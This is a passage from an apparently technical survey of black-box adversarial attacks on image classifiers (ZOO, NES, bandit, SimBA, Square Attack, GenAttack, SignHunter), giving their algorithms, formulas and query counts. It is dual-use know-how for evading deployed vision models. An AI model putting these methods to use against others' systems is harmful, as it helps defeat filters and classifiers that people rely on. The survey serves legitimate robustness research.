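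| Test | Transfer from one local model | Direct, about 8,000 queries per image | Direct, about 62,000 queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 89.8% | 98.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 99.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| MNIST, targeted | 54.5% | 73.8% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 80.3% | 97.0% | 100% |

The full direct attack beat transfer in every test, but the version with fewer queries only tied with transfer on untargeted CIFAR-10. It still needed much smaller changes there, with an average ℓ2 norm of about 80 compared with 275 (in brightness levels). Attacking several local models together narrowed the gap. In the supplement, Bhagoji and colleagues report that using two local models raised transfer's success rate on MNIST to 97.1% for untargeted attacks and 76.7% for targeted ones, the latter slightly better than the direct attack with fewer queries. Adding a third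 model with a very different design made the results worse.

The direct attacks had thousands of queries per image and full access to the scores, while the transfer attack had neither, so the experiment shows how much an attacker could gain from querying in 2018, but not which attack made better use of a given number of queries.

### When a substitute pays for itself

Suppose that training a substitute takes 10,000 queries and a direct attack takes 500 per input. The two methods then need the same number of queries at 10,000 / 500 = 20 inputs, ignoring the single query that submits each finished example. For five inputs, the direct attack needs only 2,500 queries, but for 100 inputs it needs 50,000, five times as many as the substitute.

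This assumes that both attacks succeed equally often. If they don't, the attacker should compare the number of queries per success. Let T be the training cost, q the cost of a direct attack on one input, and d and s the success rates of the direct and substitute attacks. For N inputs, each direct success costs q / d queries and each substitute success costs T / (sN). These are equal when

N = (T / q) × (d / s).

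| Direct success rate | Substitute success rate | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20 inputs |
| 100% | 50% | 40 inputs |
| 100% | 10% | 200 inputs |
| 50% | 100% | 10 inputs |

The formula treats all successes as equal. An attacker who needs every input to succeed can try the substitute first and attack the failures directly. If the direct attack always works, the break-even point is the same. For example, if the substitute works half the time, attacking 40 inputs takes 10,000 queries to train the substitute and 10,000 more to attack the 20 failures. Attacking all 40 directly also takes 20,000 queries.

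Published figures for untargeted attacks on MNIST give a rough idea of the break-even point at the time. By the doubling formula, the substitute that Chen and colleagues trained needed about 4,800 queries, and attacks made with it succeeded on 40.6% of images. The direct attack by Bhagoji and colleagues used 8,000 queries per image and succeeded on 98.4%, which puts the break-even point, in queries per success, at about 1.5 images. Their single-step version used only 196 queries per image and succeeded on 61.5%, which moves the break-even point to about 37 images. Both numbers are approximate because the two groups used different networks and different values of ε.

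By this count, an attacker with more than a few images to alter could save queries by training a substitute, unless a less reliable direct attack that needed few queries was good enough. The main advantage of direct trials was that they worked on nearly every image, including in targeted attacks. Zheng and colleagues describe a quick fall since then in the number of queries that black-box attacks need. Each time the number of queries per image halves, an attacker needs twice as many images before a substitute saves queries. Some later attacks, such as *GreedyPixel*, combine the two methods.

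## Estimating gradients from confidence scores, 2017 to 2019

ZOO, the direct attack that Chen and colleagues compared with a substitute model, is short for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimising a function using only its values, not its gradient. ZOO estimates the gradient from the classifier's scores and then follows it as a white-box attack would. This works on almost any network that returns scores, but an accurate estimate takes a very large number of queries. Later attacks used the same approach but were designed to estimate the gradient with fewer queries.

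### Measuring one pixel value at a time

To find out how much one pixel value matters, the attacker raises it slightly and queries the classifier, then lowers it by the same amount and queries again. Let f be the quantity the attacker wants to reduce, h the size of the change, and eᵢ an image that is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. The estimated slope is

ĝᵢ = [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h.

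This is a symmetric difference, one kind of finite difference. The curvature of f affects both queries equally and cancels in the subtraction, so the error is proportional to h². A one-sided difference compares one changed image with the unchanged one, and its error is proportional to h. Suppose f is the cube of a pixel's brightness, the pixel is at 0.5 and h is 0.1. The true slope is 0.75. The symmetric difference gives (0.216 − 0.064) / 0.2 = 0.76, while the one-sided difference gives (0.216 − 0.125) / 0.1 = 0.91.

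Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is about a fortieth of one level in an 8-bit image file, so a service that accepts only such files would round the change away. A small h also magnifies any random error in the scores. Some defences, such as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), exploit this by altering the scores at random.

For f, ZOO uses the margin with each score replaced by its logarithm. The untargeted version is

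f(x) = max{log s(x, y) − max log s(x, t), −κ},

where s, y and t mean the same as in the margin formula. Chen and colleagues normally set κ to 0, so f stops falling once the attack has succeeded. They found the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives nearly all of the score to one class. If a target class rises from 0.000006 to 0.000012, the ordinary margin hardly moves, but the logarithm of the target's score rises by 0.69, as it would for any other doubling.

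ZOO has no fixed perturbation budget. It minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + c · f(x),

where the first term is the squared ℓ2 norm of the perturbation and c sets how much weight misclassification gets. This formula comes from a white-box attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which uses the network's internal values where ZOO uses log scores.

Estimating a gradient one pixel value at a time takes many queries. Inception-v3 uses images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 values in total. At two queries per value, one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. An attack with 100 gradient steps would need about 54 million.

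### How ZOO avoids the full gradient

In each round, ZOO picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries and changes only those values, so it never computes a full gradient. It uses Adam, a method from neural network training, to set the size of each change according to that value's earlier slopes. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which uses curvature and needs only one more query per round, but Adam was usually faster and gave smaller perturbations.

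For large images they added three techniques:

- **A smaller search space.** The attacker searches for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, which has only 3,072 values, and enlarges it to fit the image. The image itself keeps its full resolution.
- **Gradual enlargement.** A coarse perturbation may be unable to fool the classifier, so the attacker moves to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 pixels as the search goes on.
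- **Importance sampling.** The attacker picks values more often from the regions where the perturbation has grown most, which tend to be near the main object.

Chen and colleagues used only the first technique for untargeted attacks on 150 ImageNet photographs. ZOO fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of them within 1,500 rounds, or at most 384,000 queries per image, which is fewer than estimating one full gradient would take. The perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 1.20, about three times that of the white-box attack.

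They tested all three techniques together on one photograph, chosen because the untargeted attack had failed on it. Inception-v3 gave it a score of 97.0% for "bagel", and the target was "grand piano", which started at 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It failed without gradual enlargement, and took 17,403 rounds without importance sampling. One deliberately difficult image is little evidence of how many queries the attack usually needs, but the test shows that it could need millions.

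### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed every pixel at once instead. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), adds random noise to the image and looks at how the score responds. It estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average loss over many noisy copies of the image:

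J(x) = E[F(x + σu)].

Here F is the loss, E means the average over the noise, and σ sets the noise level. The direction u has one random number for each pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

The attacker can find the gradient of J without differentiating the classifier. Write θ for the noisy image x + σu and π(θ|x) for its probability density, so that J(x) = ∫ F(θ) π(θ|x) dθ. Changing x shifts the density but leaves F(θ) alone, so only the density needs differentiating. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

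∇J(x) = E[F(θ) ∇log π(θ|x)].

For Gaussian noise, ∇log π(θ|x) is (θ − x) / σ², which equals u / σ. Therefore

∇J(x) = (1/σ) E[F(x + σu) u].

The attacker estimates the gradient by multiplying each random direction by the loss it produces and averaging the results. Directions that raise the loss get more weight than those that lower it.

Used this way, the estimate is very noisy. If the loss is about 0.60 and the noise changes it by 0.01, every direction gets a weight between 0.59 and 0.61. The common part, 0.60, says nothing about which direction is better, and it cancels only over a great many samples. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used paired directions, querying both x + σu and x − σu. With n pairs, the estimate is

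ĝ = (1/2nσ) Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

The subtraction removes the common part at once and leaves a symmetric difference like ZOO's, taken along a random direction instead of one pixel value.

The four-pixel classifier from the first section shows how this works. Its margin is 2a − b + c − 1.5d, so the true gradient is (2, −1, 1, −1.5). When every pixel is 0.5, the margin is 0.25. For simplicity, the directions in this example contain only 1 and −1.

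| Direction (a, b, c, d) | Measured slope | Slope × direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5 |
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | 3.5 | 3.5, −3.5, −3.5, −3.5 |
| Average | | 2.5, −1, −2.5, −2.5 |

The average has the wrong sign for c but the right sign for the other three pixels. The attacker follows it, lowering a and raising b, c and d, each by 0.1, and the margin falls to −0.10. The attack succeeds with five queries, four for the estimate and one for the final image. Measuring each pixel separately would have taken eight queries for the gradient alone. A step based on the first direction alone would have failed, leaving the margin at 0.10.

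### Why the error grows with the size of the image

Measuring every pixel value takes two queries per value, whereas the random method takes two queries per direction, however large the image. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this as the method's main advantage in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*. But the accuracy of the estimate still depends on the image's size.

A random direction in a space of d dimensions lies almost entirely at right angles to the gradient. Only a small part of it is useful, and the rest is error spread over the other d − 1 dimensions. If the loss is nearly linear over the range of the noise, the typical error after n pairs is

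√((d + 1) / n)

times the length of the true gradient. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many queries. With 268,203 pixel values and 50 pairs, the error is about 73 times as long as the gradient itself.

Ilyas and colleagues give a bound on the required number of samples that does not depend on the number of pixels. However, the bound concerns the gradient's length, which a few slopes are enough to estimate, while the attacker needs its direction.

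An attack can still succeed with a poor gradient estimate. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested this in *Prior Convictions* on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.05. They used the true sign for a random 20% of the gradient's values and chose the other signs at random. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. More than 60% of the images were misclassified.

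An estimate from 50 pairs is much worse than that, but the attacker takes many steps and draws new directions for each one. The errors in different steps are unrelated, so they partly cancel, while the components along the true gradient add up as long as the gradient changes slowly.

### Taking steps within the budget

Ilyas and colleagues combined NES with projected gradient descent, a standard white-box method. If F falls as the target class's score rises, each step is

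xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − η · sign(ĝ)),

where η is the step size. The clip operation returns any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value. For example, with ε = 0.05 and η = 0.01, a value that starts at 0.50 and rises at every step reaches 0.55 after five steps and stays there. If the estimated sign later changes, the value moves back down. The perturbation can therefore build up over hundreds of steps without exceeding the budget.

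This attack keeps every step, without the accept-or-reject test used in the basic loop. If a step makes the margin worse, the attack relies on later steps to correct it. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attacker can take 100 steps at 100 queries per gradient, or only ten steps with better estimates at 1,000 queries per gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues tested targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 images, random target classes and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries and a limit of one million. They estimated that their method needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimates. The bagel attack is consistent with this, as it took over 300 times their median number of queries, although ZOO was minimising the ℓ2 norm and the bagel was an unusually hard case. When the attacker could see only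 the highest score, the success rate was 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries. They also used the estimator in their attack on Google's Cloud Vision service.

### Reusing earlier estimates

NES estimates the gradient from scratch at each step, using nothing from earlier steps. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry first asked whether a better estimator could get a more accurate gradient from the same queries. Each measured slope gives one equation about the gradient, so 100 slopes give 100 equations with 268,203 unknowns. Least squares picks the shortest vector that satisfies all the equations, and they showed that this estimate has the smallest error in a standard statistical sense. They also proved that NES gives nearly the same answer when there are far fewer slopes than pixel values.

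The bound in that proof is loose. For 300,000 pixel values and 100 queries, it exceeds the largest possible difference between the two methods. The underlying reasoning is still convincing. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the equations hardly interact and a simple weighted average is close to the least-squares answer.

This leaves little room for a better estimator if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. But Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found two regularities that an attacker can use:

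- **Successive gradients are alike.** The cosine similarity between the gradients at one step and the next was typically about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.
- **Neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.** Averaging the gradient over square tiles changes its direction only moderately. With tiles of 6 by 6 pixels, the attacker has about 7,450 unknowns to estimate instead of 268,203.

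ZOO's small, enlarged perturbation had already made use of the second regularity. The new attack combined both in a method from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated choices in which the player learns only the result of the option chosen. The attacker keeps a running guess v at the gradient and improves it at every step:

1. **Draw** a random direction u.
2. **Query** two images, one moved along v + ζu and the other along v − ζu. The number ζ sets how far the attacker departs from the current guess.
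3. **Update the guess.** If the first image has the higher loss, shift v towards u; otherwise, shift it away.
4. **Move the image** a small step along v, and return to step 1 with the same v.

In this untargeted attack, the loss L rises as the classifier becomes less sure of the correct class. With p for the size of the trial movement and r for the learning rate, the update in step 3 is

v ← v + r · [L(x + p(v + ζu)) − L(x + p(v − ζu))] / (pζ) · u.

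This is the version for an ℓ2 budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker updates v with a multiplicative rule that keeps every entry between −1 and 1, then moves the image in the direction of the signs of v. To use tiles, the attacker stores one entry of v for each colour in each tile and copies it to all the pixels in that tile.

The attack updates the image after every two queries, whereas NES in the same experiments used 100 queries per step for ℓ∞ and ten for ℓ2. Two queries provide very little information about the gradient, but v combines information from all the earlier steps.

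The table compares the attacks on Inception-v3, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a limit of 10,000 queries per photograph. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only.

| Attack | ℓ∞: queries | ℓ∞: failures | ℓ2: queries | ℓ2: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Bandit, reusing gradients | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
| Bandit, reusing gradients and tiling | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

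These averages understate the improvement, because the bandit attack also succeeded on harder images where NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, the full bandit attack needed an average of 703 queries for ℓ∞ and 999 for ℓ2, which is 2.5 and 2.9 times fewer than NES. If failed attacks are counted at the full 10,000 queries each, NES needed about 4,600 queries per success under the ℓ∞ budget, and the full bandit attack needed about 1,600.

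Reusing gradients halved the failures for ℓ∞ but made little difference for ℓ2, where most of the gain came from tiling. The bandit attack's advantage over NES was also smaller on some networks other than Inception-v3. On VGG16 with an ℓ2 budget, the bandit attack failed on 17.2% of images and NES on 11.6%, although the bandit attack used about half as many queries when it succeeded. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tuned both attacks on Inception-v3 and did not adjust them for the other networks, which may partly explain the weaker results there.

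### Patches and learned directions, 2025 and 2026

More recently, *FP-ZOO* divides the image into patches and estimates slopes in only a few of them at a time. A 224 by 224 image, for example, becomes 64 patches of 28 by 28 pixels. In the main tests, each round selected 16 patches and eight random pixel values in each, for a total of 128 values, the same number as in ZOO.

The attack favours patches that have already changed a lot. With this rule alone, it would keep returning to whichever patches it happened to pick first, so in 10% of rounds it picks patches at random instead. The table compares its success rates on 100 ImageNet photographs with those of SimBA, an attack that tries random changes without estimating a gradient.

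| Network | FP-ZOO, untargeted | ZOO, untargeted | SimBA, untargeted | FP-ZOO, targeted | ZOO, targeted | SimBA, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97% | 95% | 100% | 10% | 11% | 74% |
| Inception-v3 | 79% | 76% | 92% | 2% | 2% | 55% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 82% |

The abstract gives FP-ZOO's untargeted success rate on ImageNet as 97–100%, which omits the 79% rate on Inception-v3. FP-ZOO's results differ from ZOO's by at most three images out of 100. The comparison also omitted ZOO's small search space, which Chen and colleagues had relied on for large images, so it doesn't show that patches work better than the complete ZOO attack.

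FP-ZOO was 7 to 11 seconds faster per image than this reduced ZOO in untargeted attacks, and it used less graphics memory. It is unclear whether it also used fewer queries, because one round tests 128 values in both directions, which takes 256 queries, yet some of the reported average query counts are close to 20. These figures probably count batches of queries, so they are not comparable with the counts for NES or the bandit attack.

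Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, improved the choice of random directions rather than the choice of pixels. A classifier with 1,000 classes outputs 1,000 scores, so the gradient of any loss computed from them is a weighted sum of 1,000 score gradients. At any one image, the useful directions therefore lie in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions. This space changes with the image and a black-box attacker cannot see it, but Liu and colleagues expected it to be similar across networks.

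The attacker first computes gradients on a local network, typically using 9,000 images, and gives more weight to the parts that matter most to that network's decisions. The attacker then trains an autoencoder on these gradients. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. During the attack, the attacker draws a random code and uses the autoencoder to expand it into a full-size direction. These directions resemble real gradients more than Gaussian noise does. Like a substitute attack, this method requires a local model, but the attacker uses it only to suggest directions and tests them on the target.

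Adding this to the bandit attack reduced the median ℓ2 norm of the smallest successful perturbation from 11.18 to 2.73 on bird photographs and from 10.55 to 4.00 on ImageNet. The improved attack still failed on 84% of the ImageNet images under an ℓ2 budget of 2. These tests measured perturbation size after enough queries for the attack to settle, not how many queries it needed. Liu and colleagues report a 90% cut in queries, from about 10,000 to under 1,000, but that was for a label-only attack on the bird classifier. Most of their comparisons used 100 images.

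Gradient estimates can also guide changes with no pixel limit. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied NES, the bandit attack and four other score-based methods inside a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The attacker adjusts the model's compressed version of the picture between noise-removal steps, so the finished picture can differ from the original in many pixels and still look natural. With 720 queries per image, this lowered the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best transfer attack. The low query count is not directly comparable with those of earlier attacks, which had to stay within a fixed distance of the original.

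Sun and colleagues applied the random-direction estimate to DeepSeek-OCR, which reads a page and outputs its text but returns no scores. As a substitute score, they measured how closely the new text matched the original, then estimated how that score changed along random directions. They used a larger trial step than ZOO's so that the change would survive rounding and image compression. In a pilot test, none of the untargeted attacks on nine pages reduced the similarity to 5% or less, their threshold for success.

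## Random search with confidence scores, 2017 to 2020

An attacker can also use confidence scores without estimating a gradient. Random search follows the basic loop, in which the attacker draws a random change and keeps it only if the margin falls. Every query tests a change that may become part of the final perturbation, whereas most queries in a gradient estimate only help to choose the next step. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) gives SimBA and the Square Attack as examples of this rule. The two attacks differ mainly in the changes they try.

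### SimBA

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, presented SimBA as an attack that fits in fewer than 20 lines of code. The attacker first chooses an orthonormal set of directions, which means that each direction has length 1 and any two are at right angles. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. **Pick** a direction q at random from those not yet used.
2. **Add** εq to the image and query. If the score of the correct class falls, keep the change and return to step 1.
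3. **Subtract** εq instead and query again. If the score falls, keep this change.
4. **Discard** the direction if neither change helped, and return to step 1.

Here ε is the length of one step, not the perturbation budget. In an untargeted attack, SimBA tracks the score of the correct class rather than the margin. In a targeted attack, it keeps changes that raise the target class's score. If exactly one sign helped in each direction and SimBA tried it first half the time, each direction would take 1.5 queries on average. Guo and colleagues measured between 1.4 and 1.5 queries.

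They tested two sets of directions. In the first, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. In the second, each is a wave pattern from the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves of different widths. They began with the broadest eighth of these waves and added finer ones only after using all of the broad ones. On a ResNet-50 network, 98% of the broad waves lowered the correct class's score when either added to or subtracted from the image, compared with 73% of the single pixel values. If neither lowers the score, the attack has used two queries and leaves the image unchanged.

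### How large the perturbation grows

The right angles between directions fix the size of the perturbation. After T accepted steps it is

δ = α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + … + α_T q_T,

where each α is either ε or −ε. The squared ℓ2 norm is the dot product of δ with itself, which expands into terms of the form αᵢαⱼ(qᵢ · qⱼ). The dot product is 0 for two different directions and 1 for a direction with itself, so only the T terms αᵢ² remain, and each equals ε². Therefore

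‖δ‖² = Tε², and ‖δ‖ = ε√T.

Guo and colleagues used ε = 0.2, so 400 accepted steps give a perturbation of length 0.2 × √400 = 4. If all 400 steps went in the same direction, the length would be 80. Halving ε to 0.1 would allow 1,600 accepted steps for the same length, but each would usually lower the score by less.

The four-pixel classifier from the first section has a margin of 2a − b + c − 1.5d, and every pixel starts at 0.5. Suppose the attacker tries changing one pixel at a time by 0.1, measures progress by the margin, and happens to draw b, then c, then d.

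| Query | Change tried | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.25 | starting point |
| 2 | raise b | 0.15 | keep |
| 3 | raise c | 0.25 | reject |
| 4 | lower c | 0.05 | keep |
| 5 | raise d | −0.10 | success |

Three accepted steps give an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √3, or about 0.17. Suppose the pixels form a square, with a and b above c and d, and the attacker samples a wave that runs from left to right. A step of length 0.1 changes each of the four pixels by 0.05. Lowering a and c and raising b and d reduces the margin by 0.275, to −0.025, so a single step succeeds. This works because the classifier's weights happen to follow the same left-to-right pattern. Broad waves also help on real photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.

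### SimBA's results and its main weakness

The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Directions | Untargeted: average queries | Untargeted: median | Untargeted: success | Targeted: average queries | Targeted: median | Targeted: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel values | 1,665 | 944 | 98.6% | 7,899 | 7,038 | 100% |
| Broad waves | 1,283 | 582 | 97.8% | 8,824 | 4,854 | 96.5% |

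In targeted attacks, broad waves had a lower median query count than single pixel values but a higher average, because a few images took very many queries. Attacks on about 2.5% of the images had still not succeeded after 60,000 queries. On the small images of CIFAR-10, broad waves gave no advantage, averaging 353 queries compared with 322 for single pixel values.

Guo and colleagues reported that the bandit attack needed 5,251 queries on average and succeeded on only 80.5% of images, which made SimBA look three to four times as efficient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, later tested both attacks on ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries, and their results were less favourable to SimBA. In successful attacks, SimBA with broad waves averaged 582 queries and the bandit attack 939, but SimBA failed on 12.7% of images and the bandit attack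 on 6.8%.

Andriushchenko and colleagues trace these failures to SimBA's use of each direction only once. A step that helped early on may do harm after later changes, but SimBA cannot undo it. With steps of 0.2, the perturbation reaches an ℓ2 norm of 5 after 625 accepted steps. SimBA cannot then replace a poor step with a better one, so its success rate stops rising no matter how many queries remain.

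### The Square Attack

The Square Attack recolours square patches of the image and can go back over the same area as often as necessary. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it works as follows:

1. **Start with stripes.** Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each of the three colours by either +ε or −ε at random.
2. **Choose a square.** Take the side length from a fixed schedule and pick a random position.
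3. **Recolour it.** For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random. Set every value of that colour inside the square to its original value plus that amount.
4. **Query and compare.** Keep the new square if the margin is lower than the lowest so far, and otherwise restore the previous image. Return to step 2 until the margin falls below zero or the query budget runs out.

In step 3, the attack adds 2ε or −2ε and clips the result to the budget, which leaves each value at its upper or lower limit. It also clips values to the range from 0 to 1, so very dark and very bright pixels may change by less than ε.

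Each round takes one query. The side length is √(pw²), rounded to a whole number, where w is the width of the image and p is the share of pixels to change. On ImageNet, p starts at 5% and halves eight times in a run of 10,000 queries. For an image 224 pixels wide, this gives the following sizes.

| From round | Share of pixels | Side of square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
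| 200 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

Large squares can lower the margin quickly at first, but later they are likely to overwrite helpful changes, while small squares allow finer corrections. The schedule stretches or shrinks to fit the attacker's query budget. The starting value of p is the only setting to choose, and on ResNet-50 the attack averaged fewer than 140 queries for every value tried from 1.25% to 40%. This low sensitivity to p is useful because tuning a setting on the target also uses queries.

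### Why the attack uses the whole budget

Every candidate in the Square Attack sits at the edge of the ℓ∞ budget. A linear approximation explains why this is a good place to search. If gᵢ is the slope of the margin for pixel value i, then for a small perturbation

M(x + δ) ≈ M(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

The ℓ∞ norm limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can minimise each term on its own. A term is lowest when δᵢ has the opposite sign to gᵢ and is as large as the budget allows. The best perturbation therefore changes every value by ε or −ε, which puts it at a corner of the allowed region.

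Moon, An and Song (2019) made this argument in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* and checked it with a white-box attack on CIFAR-10. The attack could change each pixel by any amount within the budget, but most of the changes it found were at the limit. A real network's margin is not linear, so the best perturbation may not be exactly at a corner. Searching only the corners still simplifies the problem, because each pixel value has two options and the attacker does not have to choose a step size.

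Changing every value in a 224 by 224 photograph by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 19.4, almost five times the average of 3.98 that Guo and colleagues reported for SimBA, so the query counts of the two attacks can't be compared directly.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also designed an ℓ2 version, in which changing one area more means changing another less. It picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one and uses the freed ℓ2 budget to strengthen the perturbation in the other. On images where this attack, SimBA and the bandit attack all succeeded, it averaged 287 queries against ResNet-50, compared with 563 for SimBA.

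### Why squares suit convolutional networks

A convolutional network first slides small filters across the image, computing a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter at each position. A perturbation can change this sum most when it covers all of those pixels. If the attacker may change only a fixed number of pixels, it makes sense to arrange them so that they fully cover as many filter positions as possible.

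Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of pixels, an exact or nearly exact square always gives a square filter the most positions. A filter of s by s pixels fits inside a rectangle of a by b pixels in (a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) positions. With 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square gives 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle gives 14, a 3 by 12 rectangle gives 10 and a 2 by 18 strip gives none. The proof only concerns the largest possible effect on the network's first layer, so it does not establish that squares lower the margin fastest.

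They also tested each design choice on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and ε = 0.05. Every version succeeded on all the images within 10,000 queries.

| Pixels changed | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | separate for each value | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | one per colour | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | separate for each value | stripes | 153 | 15 |
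| Rectangle | one per colour | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per colour | random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per colour | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels mattered far more than the exact shape. Squares needed less than a quarter as many queries as scattered pixels, but only about a fifth fewer than rectangles. The rectangles also varied in area between rounds, so shape alone may not explain that difference. The attack worked equally well on three networks with dilated convolutions, although the argument applies less directly to them because their filters skip pixels.

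Using one sign per colour halved the average number of queries for squares. If neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, the effects of a uniform shift add up, while those of separate random signs mostly cancel. In a square of side h where every gradient is the same, the effect of a uniform shift is proportional to h², compared with roughly h for random signs. If the side is 50 pixels, the uniform shift has about 50 times the effect.

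However, a uniform square cannot follow very fine patterns. If the gradient alternates in sign from pixel to pixel, the effects inside a uniform 2 by 2 square cancel exactly. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore prove steady progress on smooth functions only for the slower version with separate signs, and they also assume no perturbation budget.

Random search also has an advantage when a network's gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, using an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. A white-box gradient attack with 100 random restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of the Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

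### Genetic search with GenAttack

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) had already used a genetic search, like the earlier one on PDF malware, to attack image classifiers without gradients. The attack keeps six candidate images, all within the ℓ∞ budget. In each generation, it copies the best candidate unchanged and creates five new ones from pairs of parents, choosing parents with better scores more often. Each pixel value in a new candidate comes from one of its two parents, and random noise then alters some of the values.

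This search scaled badly until Alzantot and colleagues added two improvements. They searched for a perturbation of 96 by 96 pixels and enlarged it, and they reduced the random noise whenever the best candidate stopped improving. Together these cut the median for targeted ImageNet attacks on Inception-v3 from 97,493 queries to 11,081, and the attack succeeded on all 100 images. NES's median was close, at 11,550 queries for the same ε. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, GenAttack's medians were 996 and 804, compared with more than two million for ZOO. That comparison favours GenAttack because ZOO was also minimising the perturbation.

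GenAttack showed that a targeted attack on a large network could match the best gradient-estimating attacks without estimating gradients. It also worked against a classifier that first compressed each image as a JPEG, which makes small changes in the scores unreliable. In that test it succeeded on 89% of ImageNet photographs, although with three times the usual ε, while ZOO failed on all of them.

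### Block flipping and sign search

Moon and colleagues' attack searches the corners of the ℓ∞ budget more systematically than the Square Attack. It starts by perturbing every pixel value by −ε and divides the perturbation into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, with separate blocks for each colour, which gives only 192 blocks at first on Inception-v3. The attack measures how much flipping each block to +ε would help, then flips the most useful blocks first. It next checks whether flipping any of them back would help, divides every block into four and repeats the process.

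Measuring every block again after each flip would take too many queries, so the attack ranks the blocks by their old measurements and remeasures only the top one. If that block still ranks first, the attack flips it. This shortcut is exact only if flipping one block never makes another more useful, and Moon and colleagues give a simple counterexample. The attack still worked well in practice. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, it succeeded on 48.0% of images, slightly more than the 47.2% of a white-box gradient attack.

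*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduced SignHunter, an attack that looks only for the sign of each slope. It starts with a random guess and flips every sign at once. It then flips the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on, and undoes any flip that does not help. On the four-pixel classifier with ε = 0.1, a search that starts by raising all four pixels goes as follows.

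| Query | Signs flipped | Resulting signs (a, b, c, d) | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | +, +, +, + | 0.30 | starting point |
| 2 | all | −, −, −, − | 0.20 | keep |
| 3 | a and b | +, +, −, − | 0.40 | undo |
| 4 | c and d | −, −, +, + | 0.10 | keep |
| 5 | a | +, −, +, + | 0.50 | undo |
| 6 | b | −, +, +, + | −0.10 | success |

The attack succeeds even though the sign for c is still wrong. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that correct signs for the 30% of pixel values with the steepest slopes were enough to fool three networks on about 70% of images. They also proved that if the margin is close to linear, a complete search does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method, which uses the true gradient. A complete search of an Inception-v3 image would take about a million queries, but most attacks succeed with far fewer.

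### The original query counts

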